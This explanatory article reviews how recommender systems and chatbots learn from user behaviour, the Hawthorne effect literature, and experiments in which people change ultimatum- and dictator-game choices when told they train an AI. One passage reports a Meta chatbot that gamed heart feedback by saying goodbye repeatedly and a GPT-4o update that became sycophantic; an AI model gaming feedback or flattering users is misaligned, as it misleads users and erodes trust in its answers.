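# How people behave when they know their behaviour is training an AI, and what they should be told

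## How AI systems learn from what people do

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve by learning from the people who use them. A video app records how long each viewer watches, and a chatbot company records which answers its users mark as good. Software then adjusts the system to produce more of what drew a favourable response. Researchers have begun to ask whether training awareness, the knowledge that one's behaviour will train an AI system, changes how people act. This research draws on older psychological work about people who know they are being watched, and on studies of recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees next.

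### From an action to a changed model

An AI model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the model's outputs score better against a set of examples. A record of behaviour can serve as an example if it includes the information the system had about the user, what it showed them and what they did next. Engineers have to turn the user's action into a number, and in doing so they decide what the action means.

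The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, turns viewing into training values for OneRec-V2, the model that chooses videos for its feed. Suppose a user watches 24 seconds of a 30-second clip and swipes on. The app logs the clip's length and the playing time. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the system calculates the share of the user's earlier clips of similar length that she played for 24 seconds or less. If she did so for 17 out of 20, the new clip scores 0.85. The system then pools the scores from many viewings into a batch. Viewings in the top quarter of the batch get a value of +1, and any video on which a user pressed "dislike" gets −1. Everything else gets 0 and is left out.

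The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely and its penalised outputs less likely. After a +1, the model's parameters shift so that it becomes more likely to pick that clip for someone with that viewing history. Kuaishou tested the finished system on live traffic and again judged it by users' behaviour. Time spent in the app rose by 0.467% compared with the previous version, and by 0.741% in a lighter edition of the app.

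A user's actions can quickly affect the model. Kuaishou updates one of its recommenders every day on new user interactions, according to *OneRec-Think* (2025). Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, described in *TAGR* (2026), trains continually on incoming logs and periodically sends the new parameters to the machines that serve users.

Engineers can assign different numbers to the same action in different systems. When a user swipes away from a long clip after three seconds, the clip almost always gets a 0 at this stage of OneRec-V2's training. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for building user profiles from short-video logs, the same swipe counts against the clip, because a view must last more than seven seconds or reach the end to count as real.

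Chatbot companies can use much the same method. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this with Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold an answer they like and choose a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive hearts, so the researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of which had them. They used these examples to train a reward model, a separate, smaller model that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a heart. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring one. The researchers also used two other reward models, built from expert annotators' judgements, to train the chatbot for helpfulness and safety in the same way.

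Meta tested the resulting versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The version that gave hearts the most weight got 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1. The share of its answers containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one, though few of those users can have meant to encourage more goodbyes.

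OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an update to its model GPT-4o. The company later judged that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter.

### Explicit feedback and implicit signals

Pressing a heart, a thumbs-down or "dislike" is explicit feedback, which a user gives on purpose. Playing time is an implicit signal, from which a system infers a judgement the user did not set out to give. Many systems use both. The social network X (2026) has published a description of its "For You" feed that lists fifteen actions whose probability a model predicts for every post. These actions include explicit feedback, such as likes and reports to moderators, and implicit signals, such as clicks, enlarged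 photos and time spent looking. The post's score is a weighted sum of the predictions, with negative weights for actions such as blocking the author.

Conversation yields implicit signals too. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The user wants a shorter answer. The training method treats the complaint as evidence about the first answer. For each word of that answer (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), it computes

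log P(word | question, complaint) − log P(word | question),

where both probabilities also take account of the words before it. A positive result means that the word looks better in the light of the complaint, and training reinforces it; a negative result pushes the word down. The user has pressed no button and rated nothing.

Engineers like implicit signals because they are plentiful. Every time a person opens a video, the system can record how long it plays, whereas people leave a heart on one message in a thousand. Explicit feedback also takes effort, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the few users who gave it were the more expressive ones, which skews the data towards them.

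Researchers disagree about what separates explicit from implicit feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes them partly by awareness. People who give explicit feedback know that a system will treat it as a judgement, while people who give implicit feedback are doing a task of their own and may not know. Han and colleagues call the heart implicit, although people choose it to express something. Li and colleagues also count likes as implicit. After interviewing 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, they added a category of "intentional implicit feedback" for people who skip or click a post because they expect the algorithm to register it.

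The user's purpose seems the most workable way to distinguish explicit from implicit feedback, but it depends on what the user knows. A viewer cannot use a swipe to communicate a preference until she suspects that a system is tracking it. Telling people about an implicit signal may therefore make it close to explicit feedback, and a company that still treats it as unguarded behaviour will misread it.

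### The exogeneity assumption

Systems that learn from behaviour usually rest on what economists and computer scientists call the exogeneity assumption: a person's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that learns from the response. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, put it in terms of likes. As long as a user's tastes stay the same, she will like a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm recommended it. For a particular user, with B for the behaviour, Z for the item and A for the algorithm, the assumption is

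P(B | Z, A) = P(B | Z).

Companies train the next model on records that the last one produced. When Kuaishou's engineers built the first version of OneRec, an older recommendation system had chosen almost all the videos in their training data. To use that data, they had to assume that viewers would react to a clip the same way under the new system. They later compared two ways of training on user feedback. With data from the older system alone, comments in the main app fell by 5.0% against the baseline. When the data also included OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%. Behaviour under one algorithm was evidently an imperfect guide to behaviour under another, but viewers had not necessarily adapted to either, since the two systems also picked different videos.

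Assuming that people don't adapt their behaviour to the model keeps the mathematics simple. Latent factor models, a standard family of recommenders, predict interest from features of the user and features of the item. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that these models have no term for the model itself. To add one, a platform would need to know why people act as they do. But the log records the same skip whether someone skipped a video because it bored her or because she feared that watching it would fill her feed with more of the same. The second reason is an example of strategization, which means adapting one's behaviour to an algorithm to get better results from it later.

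Kuaishou's engineers assume exogeneity when they write that user signals "directly reflect real user preferences". The assumption worked well enough as an approximation, since time in the app went up. But time in the app comes from the same behaviour as the signals, so the increase doesn't show whether the signals measure what people want.

The assumption can also fail when people aren't trying to get a better feed for themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their choices when they learned that those choices would train an AI, whether or not they stood to gain from the training.

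### Four states of knowledge

Knowing that your behaviour is training an AI can mean several things, which a single choice in the ultimatum game can distinguish. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts, both get their shares; if she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose Ana's partner offers her $2 out of $10. She would gain $2 by accepting, but people often reject offers this low because they find them unfair.

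Ana plays on her phone and may not know that the app is logging her answer. If she doesn't, her answer depends on what she thinks of the $2 and of the person who offered it.

Ana may know that researchers are recording her answer. The 103 people in the control group of an experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, knew they were being studied because they had consented to take part. Ana might now refuse the $2 to look principled. Any change that comes from knowing that one is observed or studied is called reactivity, and the Hawthorne effect is an older, looser name for it. If Ana guesses what the researchers hope to see and supplies it, psychologists call this a demand effect. People can also react to being observed by a machine. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves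 as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that an AI values analytical traits. Those people were trying to impress an AI rather than teach it.

Ana may know that her answer will train an AI. If so, she has another consequence to consider, because accepting the $2 may teach the AI that $2 is enough. Treiman and colleagues told another 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, but did not explain what the training involved. These players rejected more of the low offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but responded no differently to offers of $4 to $6.

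Ana's choice may also depend on what she knows about how the AI learns. If it learns to make the offers that people accept, rejecting an offer is worth losing $2 to her. If it learns only from how long she hesitates, she loses the $2 and the AI learns nothing from her rejection. She can therefore want the same outcome in both cases and act differently. The music experiment by Cen and colleagues isolates the effect of this kind of knowledge. All participants knew that the study would learn musical tastes from their behaviour, but some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The people who read about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much. Every participant heard randomly chosen songs, so the recommendations cannot explain the difference.

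Each comparison between two of these states answers a separate question.

| Ana's knowledge before and after | What a change in her answer would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Unaware of observation → aware of observation | Reactivity to being watched |
| Aware of observation → aware that it trains an AI | Training awareness on its own |
| Aware that it trains an AI → aware of how the AI learns | Knowledge of which behaviour counts |
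| Unaware of observation → aware that it trains an AI | Being watched and training awareness, mixed together |
| Aware of observation → aware of how the AI learns | Training awareness and knowledge of the method, mixed together |
| Unaware of observation → aware of how the AI learns | The combined effect of full disclosure |

The mixed comparisons are easy to misread because their effects can cancel out. If being watched made Ana more willing to accept $2 and training an AI made her more willing to refuse it, a study comparing people who knew about neither with people who knew about both might find no difference. They are also the comparisons that matter most to a company. When an app first announces that it learns from viewing time, some of its users may move across two or three states at once, whereas participants in laboratory experiments start out knowing that they are in a study.

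What people have read or heard is only a rough guide to what they know. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players of the ultimatum game choose whether to allow AI training and whether to read an explanation of how it would use their data. Players who opted in without reading the explanation behaved much like players who had heard nothing about training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because players chose whether to read it, part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who reads such explanations. People can also have false beliefs about the AI, and they will act on those too.

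Experiments can measure in which direction each kind of knowledge changes behaviour, by how much, and for how long. Deciding what people are owed when a system learns from them requires a judgement about which of the four states a company may leave them in. Disclosure means telling people that their behaviour trains a system and how, and it is meant to move them from one state to another. Consent also requires their informed and voluntary permission. In the 2026 experiment, most players gave permission, but most declined to read what it was for.

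## The effect of being watched: the Hawthorne studies and later research

Long before anyone trained an AI on people's behaviour, psychologists and doctors studied how people act when they know they are being observed. The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone factory whose own records give little support to the textbook story that workers produced more simply because researchers were paying attention to them. Later research has found that people do change their behaviour under observation in other settings, and some of this research bears directly on people who work with AI.

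### The Hawthorne experiments

The Hawthorne Works, outside Chicago, made telephone equipment for AT&T and employed about 35,000 people. In 1924, the US National Research Council began experiments there to find out whether better lighting raised productivity. Levitt and List (2009) reconstruct the experiments in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* Engineers worked with three departments of women who assembled relays (a kind of switch) and wound coils of wire. The engineers varied the artificial light between 4 and 36 foot-candles (roughly 40 to 390 lux) and told the workers about each change. In the last phase, they moved one group to a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps, reaching 1.4 foot-candles for one day. The experiments ended in April 1927.

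Jones (1992) quotes a 1971 textbook: "No matter what the researchers did, productivity went up". Yet nobody had formally analysed the lighting data, and historians thought the records were lost until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston.

In the first year, as in the textbook story, output rose to about 10% above its starting level during the experiments and slipped back when the engineers stopped for the summer. In the second year, the engineers changed the light in only one of the three rooms, but output rose in the other two as well. It fell in all three the next summer, so the workers probably just produced less in summer. The engineers always changed the light on a Monday. Output jumped on those days, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the light stayed the same, because Saturday's output was always very low.

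Levitt and List then allowed for trends, weather, holidays, defective parts and the day of the week. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were going on than before they began, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days from the same room and month. Workers responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight, which fits a Hawthorne effect. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. Levitt and List call the patterns in the textbooks "entirely fictional" and treat the remaining results as weak evidence of a subtler effect.

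A second series of experiments ran from 1927 to 1932. *The Hawthorne defect* (Rice, 1982) describes how researchers secretly measured the output of five relay assemblers for two weeks, then moved them to a separate test room to try out different rest breaks and working hours. Comparing output before and after the move doesn't isolate the effect of observation, because the women also changed rooms, managers supervised them closely, and the company removed some of them for insubordination. Levitt and List examined daily records from this series and again found little support for the effect. Kompier (2006), in *The “Hawthorne effect” is a myth, but what keeps the story going?*, found no proof of it in the original data. *Relay Assembly Test Room* (2009), a short history of the experiments, reports that researchers observed fourteen men in another room at the plant without altering their working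 conditions, and the men's output did not change.

### Reviews of later studies

The term "Hawthorne effect" first appeared in a methods textbook in 1953, and researchers went on to look for the effect elsewhere. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, collected 19 studies designed to detect or measure it, all but one of them from the health sciences. Fourteen had yes-or-no outcomes that the reviewers could pool, and the combined odds ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. With p₁ for the share of people who do something when they know about the study or take part in it, and p₀ for the share who do it otherwise, the odds ratio is

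[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

If half of an unobserved group cleans its hands, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% of an observed group does.

The studies behind this average had very different results. The review's measure of inconsistency, I², was 93%, so chance explains little of the variation between them. The table gives five of the results that McCambridge and colleagues collected.

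| Behaviour | What the researchers did | Comparison group | Group under study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care staff use hand rub when they should | Announced that they would observe | 29% | 45% |
| Paediatricians prescribe antibiotics for viral illness | Recorded consultations and used questionnaires | 46% | 17% |
| Obstetricians estimate a baby's weight to within 10% | Told them about a study of their accuracy | 67.9% | 68.5% |
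| Swedish citizens vote | Interviewed them before the election and not after it | 93% | 95% |
| People take up bowel cancer screening within six weeks | Sent a questionnaire with the test kit | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Doctors know what good practice is for hand rub and antibiotics and can follow it at once, but an obstetrician can't estimate weights more accurately just by wanting to. The largest differences also come from observational studies, in which other things may have changed. For example, the researchers had measured the 29% for hand rub ten months earlier. The five randomised trials in the pooled analysis gave an odds ratio of only 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect).

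Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, updated the review with 15 newer studies of outpatients, health workers and healthy people. Their pooled odds ratio was higher, at 1.41, but nearly all of the effect came from the seven weaker studies, which had a pooled odds ratio of 1.79. The eight better studies had a pooled odds ratio of 1.04, which was not statistically significant. Some of the 15 studies compared people who had agreed to take part in research with people who had not, and these groups may have differed from the start.

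A camera resembles an app's silent logging more than a researcher with a clipboard does. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies and found that 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. In seven studies, 48% said they had noticed the camera. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice every change in their own behaviour.

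People evidently do behave differently when they are watched, but the effect is small on average and depends heavily on the task. The figure of 1.17 from hospitals therefore cannot be used to predict how many people will skip a video.

McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is "no single Hawthorne effect" and asked researchers to say what they meant whenever they used the term. Researchers had applied it to answering a questionnaire, working in front of an observer and enrolling in a trial, which may affect people in different ways. They also tended to use it after a study to explain a disappointing result. In 60 years the idea had led to little knowledge of when or why such effects occur. *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) proposed the phrase in its title as a starting point for better concepts.

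Berkhout and colleagues kept the name "Hawthorne effect" but redefined it as an interaction of four biases, including selection bias. Their definition combines reactivity, which changes what a given person does, with selection effects, which change who is in the data. A company that trains an AI on volunteers could have either problem without the other.

### Why people behave differently

People may care what an observer thinks of them even when the observer can neither reward nor punish them. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people in the United States who sorted 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each answer they saw an AI's suggestion, which they knew to be right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was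 correct. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear the result. Half learned in advance that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

The other group switched to the AI's answer in 44% of rounds, and the people who expected a review did so 4.5 percentage points less often. Their final answers were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the other group. Both groups were equally accurate before they saw the AI's suggestion, so those expecting a review had not become worse at recognising pictures. They were less accurate in the end because they turned down good advice. Almog estimates that the answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time. An exploratory analysis found the effect among ethnic minority participants but not white participants, although the groups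 were small.

Almog attributes the change to concern about image, and 42 people in the review group said the coming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the other group. But some may have guessed that the researcher would prefer them to think for themselves, and the instructions drew their attention to a number they might otherwise have ignored. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a review changes behaviour than of why it does. It also shows that observation can make people do worse. Hospital staff who want to impress an observer clean their hands, as they should anyway. Almog's participants apparently thought that relying on an AI would look bad, so they relied on it less and were less accurate.

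Paying attention to their own conduct can change how people behave, even when there is nobody to impress. The people who received a questionnaire with their bowel cancer test may not have thought much about screening until they read the questions. Five studies of health questionnaires in the review by McCambridge and colleagues gave a combined odds ratio of 1.11, at the edge of statistical significance. Herath and colleagues suggest that a camera may work in a similar way, by prompting people to compare what they are doing with their own standards.

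Researchers have better measurements of demand effects. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, ran experiments with about 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks. They deliberately created the effect that researchers usually try to avoid. They told some participants that they expected people to give, invest or work more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If people want to please the researcher, and if any hints already in the experiment are weaker than these explicit statements, then undistorted behaviour must lie between the two groups:

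average when told "less" ≤ undistorted average ≤ average when told "more".

The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers told participants they would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the gap grew to about 0.6. People can therefore respond strongly to a researcher's wishes, but usually only when the researcher states them as a request.

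Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, repeated one of the tasks, the dictator game, in which a player divides a dollar with a stranger who has no say. Among participants who read that the researchers expected generosity, 57% believed this was the hypothesis, compared with 14% of the control group. Participants who read this gave away 35 cents on average and the control group gave 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two further experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes towards social groups, also found no effect on people's responses.

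Demand effects are less predictable than these averages suggest. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, combined 252 results from 52 studies, most of them done in person with students. On average, people moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the researchers would expect the effect in a new study to fall anywhere from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 against it. People can resist a hypothesis they dislike. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment in which keen players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson nevertheless judge in their 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that the impact is likely to be limited and that good experimental design is normally enough to deal with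 it.

The exceptions matter more than the average for research on training awareness. Treiman and colleagues used the ultimatum game, and people responding to offers in that game were among the most sensitive to demand in the 2019 experiments, with a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations even when the experimenters only stated an expectation. Demand may also complicate the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, since people who read that an algorithm gives weight to likes may take this as a request to press the like button.

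Fear of consequences is the hardest of these mechanisms to measure. Workers on online research platforms need high approval ratings to keep getting work, and Woodley and colleagues note that these workers may worry that a researcher will reject their answers. Berkhout and colleagues report that how hospital staff react depends on the observer's authority. But people who fear a superior usually also want that superior's good opinion, and neither review of the Hawthorne effect gives a separate figure for fear.

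Several mechanisms may operate at once, though a study's design can sometimes rule one out. The paediatricians who prescribed fewer antibiotics had agreed to a study of how doctors communicate. They did not know the researchers were interested in prescriptions, so they could hardly have been trying to produce the result the researchers wanted. They may still have wanted to look like careful doctors, or have paid more attention to their work.

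### How quickly reactivity fades

Reactivity can begin within minutes. In one hand-hygiene study that Berkhout and colleagues describe, staff began to change their habits about 14 minutes after an observer appeared and changed them further after 50 minutes.

The effect of being watched can fade within days or hours. In a study of outpatient clinics that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, patients rated the quality of care 13% higher when a researcher sat in on consultations. After 10 to 15 consultations, the ratings had returned to their earlier level, even though the researcher was still there. Six of the studies in the camera review also reported that people became more comfortable and reacted less the longer they spent on camera, though all six relied on what participants said.

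A new announcement can bring the reaction back. Researchers in an intensive care unit twice alternated secret and announced observation. Hand hygiene rose from 47% to 55% the first time and from 48% to 56% the second, so the staff had returned to their old habits in between and then responded as strongly as before. The effect in Almog's experiment held steady through all 50 rounds, but the session took only about half an hour and the participants knew that the review was still to come. People seem to get used to being observed when nothing comes of it, but to stay alert while they expect to be judged.

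There is little evidence about longer periods. Only two of the 19 studies in the 2014 review found effects beyond six months. Both questioned people repeatedly and relied on what they said about their own smoking or drinking.

### Separating reactivity from training awareness

A watched person cares what the observer thinks, while a person training an AI may care what the AI will later do. Treiman and colleagues studied all the players in their ultimatum game but told only some that their play would train an AI. Being watched therefore cannot by itself explain why the players who were told rejected more low offers.

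The message about training could still make people feel more closely observed. Even the webcam icon in Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum-game studies could have had that effect. People might also infer from the message what the researchers hope to find. The figures for demand effects in the ultimatum game give a rough idea of how much this could change their behaviour.

Researchers can learn more about people's motives by varying what the AI will do. If Ana, the player with the $2 offer, wants to look principled, it should not matter to her whether the AI will go on to make offers to other people or the researchers will delete it after the session. If she wants to teach it to make fair offers, she has a reason to turn down the $2 only if it will make offers to other people. Researchers can also vary who sees her answer. A promise that no person will ever see it should weaken her concern for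 her reputation, but the AI would still learn from it.

The two motives can also combine. Ana might reject the $2 so that the researchers will see her as someone who teaches an AI to be fair. Her choice would then depend on what the AI will do later, but only while she believed someone was watching. To detect this, an experiment would have to vary both what the AI will do later and whether her answer is private.

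## Experiments in which people are told that their choices train an AI

Two research groups have run experiments in which people knew that their choices would train an AI. At Washington University in St. Louis, Treiman and colleagues found that people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair, even when only strangers would deal with it. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports that students in Frankfurt ignored an AI's effect on strangers unless they themselves might lose out. These results seem to conflict, but the groups used different games and compared different things.

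### The ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, such as $2 out of $10, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments responders often reject offers of less than 30% of the total. One prominent explanation, which Treiman and colleagues cite, is that low offers make people angry and they reject them to punish the proposer.

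In the dictator game, unlike the ultimatum game, the receiver cannot reject what the dictator gives. *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder* used both games, treating dictators' gifts as a measure of active cooperation and responders' rejections in the ultimatum game as a measure of punishment.

An AI could learn about fairness from either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, but people would teach it differently in each. A responder in the ultimatum game teaches fairness by rejecting an unfair offer, which also punishes the proposer. A dictator has to give up money she could keep, even though nobody has wronged her.

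### Rejecting low offers to train an AI

Treiman and colleagues recruited players through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first of their two experiments from 2023, each player responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from people in a separate experiment. In every round, players in the training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". They expected to play against this AI in a follow-up session.

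The 110 players in this group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the 103 players in the control group (t = 2.62, p = 0.01, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred). The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, but the test result and the group sizes, n₁ and n₂, give a rough size for the effect in standard deviations:

d ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.62 × √(1/110 + 1/103) ≈ 0.36.

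These players may simply have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. The researchers paid each player a bonus of 5% of her earnings from one randomly chosen round, and promised 15% in the follow-up session. If all six amounts came up equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. Teaching the AI to offer her $5 instead of $2 could earn her an extra 45 cents in the follow-up.

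The second experiment removed this incentive for some players. Of 335 people, 127 expected to face the AI they trained, 107 were told that only other participants would face it, and 101 were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.62 standard deviations among those training the AI for themselves (t = 4.67) and 0.69 among those training it for others (t = 4.99). The two training groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.69). Both also rejected more fair offers than the control group, apparently because they rejected more $4 offers, which both groups in the first experiment had accepted equally often.

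Demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenters want, are unlikely to explain differences this large. When experimenters told groups of responders in this game that they expected opposite behaviour, the groups' choices differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. However, the effect in the first experiment is close enough to that range that demand effects could explain much of it.

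Players who trained an AI for strangers may still have hoped that strangers were training one fairly for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest ruling this out by running a single session with no follow-up. The extra rejections do not seem to come from a simple dislike of AI, since players in both experiments responded to human and AI partners alike.

### What a rejection teaches the AI

Whether Ana helps anyone by rejecting $2 depends on how the AI learns. Suppose it tries to earn as much as possible as a proposer. If it offers x dollars out of 10, it can expect to earn

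(10 − x) × P(Ana accepts x).

If a participant always accepts $4 out of $10, the AI earns $6 by offering that amount. If it offers $2, it earns $8 when she accepts and nothing when she refuses. Once she accepts $2 less than 75% of the time, the AI earns more on average by offering $4, so her rejections have raised its offer.

An AI that learned to minimise Ana's earnings would keep offering $2, because she gets nothing when she rejects it. An AI that learned to match her sense of fairness would start offering whatever she seemed to consider fair.

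Treiman and colleagues did not tell players which kind of AI they were training, so the results depend on what the players assumed. The researchers expect that people would reject more offers if they knew the AI's goal was to maximise its own reward. If so, the same notice that "your choices train an AI" could have a much larger effect in one product than in another.

### Removing the webcam and the future opponent

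Treiman and colleagues reported five experiments in their 2024 paper, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a press release from their university. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a newspaper account of the work, describes two designs that match the two 2023 experiments. Those two may well be among the five, so it would be wrong to count seven separate findings.

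Another experiment tested whether players gave up money to make the AI fairer because the webcam picture made them feel watched. The researchers removed the picture from the training group's screens, and players still gave up money. The picture was therefore probably not the cause, but players still knew that their choices were being recorded for an AI to learn from.

TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which players were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI after they had trained it. The results were again very similar. If Ana rejects $2 to protect people from a stingy AI, she should stop once there is nobody to protect. The players apparently kept rejecting low offers, which suggests that many were not thinking about the AI's later behaviour. They could still have imagined that someone outside the study would use it.

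The researchers did not ask players about their motives. According to WashU, Kool thinks there may be a simpler explanation, that the experiment just brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They could just be taking the easy way out", he said. On this view, the message about training reminds people of fairness, and they respond without working out what the AI will learn.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this idea by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, players responded to offers as before, but the AI was learning to respond to offers too. In a follow-up session, either the players or other participants would make proposals to it. A player who accepted $2 would earn $2 and teach the AI to accept low offers. If she made the proposals later, she could offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejected the $2, she would lose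 that money and could also earn less in the follow-up session.

Players rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is evidence against the idea that players reject offers to gain more later. It is weaker evidence that they rely on intuition, because a person can think carefully and still decide that she wants an AI to refuse unfair treatment. To test whether the rejections come from intuition or deliberation, researchers could give some players only a few seconds to decide and make others wait before deciding.

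### Behaviour after the training ends

In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues also invited players back for a second session and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. According to Government Technology, the first session took only about five minutes, and the second came two or three days later.

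Unlike some reactions to being watched, the new behaviour continued after its apparent cause was gone, though nobody knows whether it would have lasted for weeks. By contrast, the intensive-care staff who cleaned their hands more often under announced observation went back to their old habits when the observation stopped.

The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, meaning a response that a familiar situation triggers without much thought, even after the original reason for it has gone. But five minutes is very little practice for forming a habit. A player might instead have remembered turning down $2 on Monday and wanted to be consistent on Wednesday. Or the first session might have changed her mind about what counts as a fair offer. She might also have doubted the researchers' assurance that the training was over. And if the players who cared most about fairness were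 the most likely to return, the second session's results would overstate the effect.

An experiment could tell some of these explanations apart by changing how the game looks and how much money is at stake. A habit tied to a particular screen should weaken when the screen changes, while a new opinion that 20% is unfair should carry over from $10 to $50. Researchers could also pay another group to reject low offers in the first session, without mentioning AI or fairness. If those players kept rejecting them after the payments stopped, habit would be the better explanation.

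Whatever the cause, this persistence makes it harder to measure how people behave when they don't think they are training an AI. A company could not simply tell people that training had stopped and then start recording their behaviour.

### Training an AI as a dictator

Klockmann and colleagues used the dictator game and told all participants about the training. Participants first earned money by completing tedious tasks. The researchers then paired them and made one member of each pair the dictator. The dictator chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of which (the "selfish option") always gave her at least as much as the other. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, learned from these choices and made a 31st choice for her. The pair received the amounts from the algorithm's choice and from one of the dictator's own choices,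 drawn at random.

The 161 dictators were in five groups. In the table, "strangers" are a pair of later participants whose payments also depended on an algorithm trained partly on the dictator's choices.

| Group | What the dictator knew about the AI's decisions | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (34 dictators) | They affect her own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
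| Strangers (34) | They also affect a later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Strangers and a share (30) | She also gets half of what the later dictator gets from the AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Strangers and a risky share (31) | She may get half of the later receiver's amount instead, with a 50% chance | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Risk only (32) | They affect her own pair, with a 50% chance that the two swap payments | 63.9% | 58.2% |

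Dictators' choices did not detectably change when they learned that the AI would affect strangers, or when they were given a share in the later dictator's earnings. When that share became risky, selfish choices fell by 14 percentage points (p < 0.001). Dictators then had some reason to care about receivers, because they might end up with a receiver's payment.

The researchers also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the other person's money. They assumed that a dictator chooses as if to maximise

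(1 − w) × her own payment + w × the receiver's payment,

where w can differ depending on which of them gets more. A dictator with w = 0 cares only about herself, and one with w = 0.5 cares equally about both. Suppose she can have €8 and leave the receiver €2, or have €6 and leave €5. She should choose the second if w is above 0.4. When dictators were ahead, w was 0.395 in the baseline group and 0.506 in the risky-share group, so a typical dictator in the first group would narrowly keep the €8 and one in the second would give it up.

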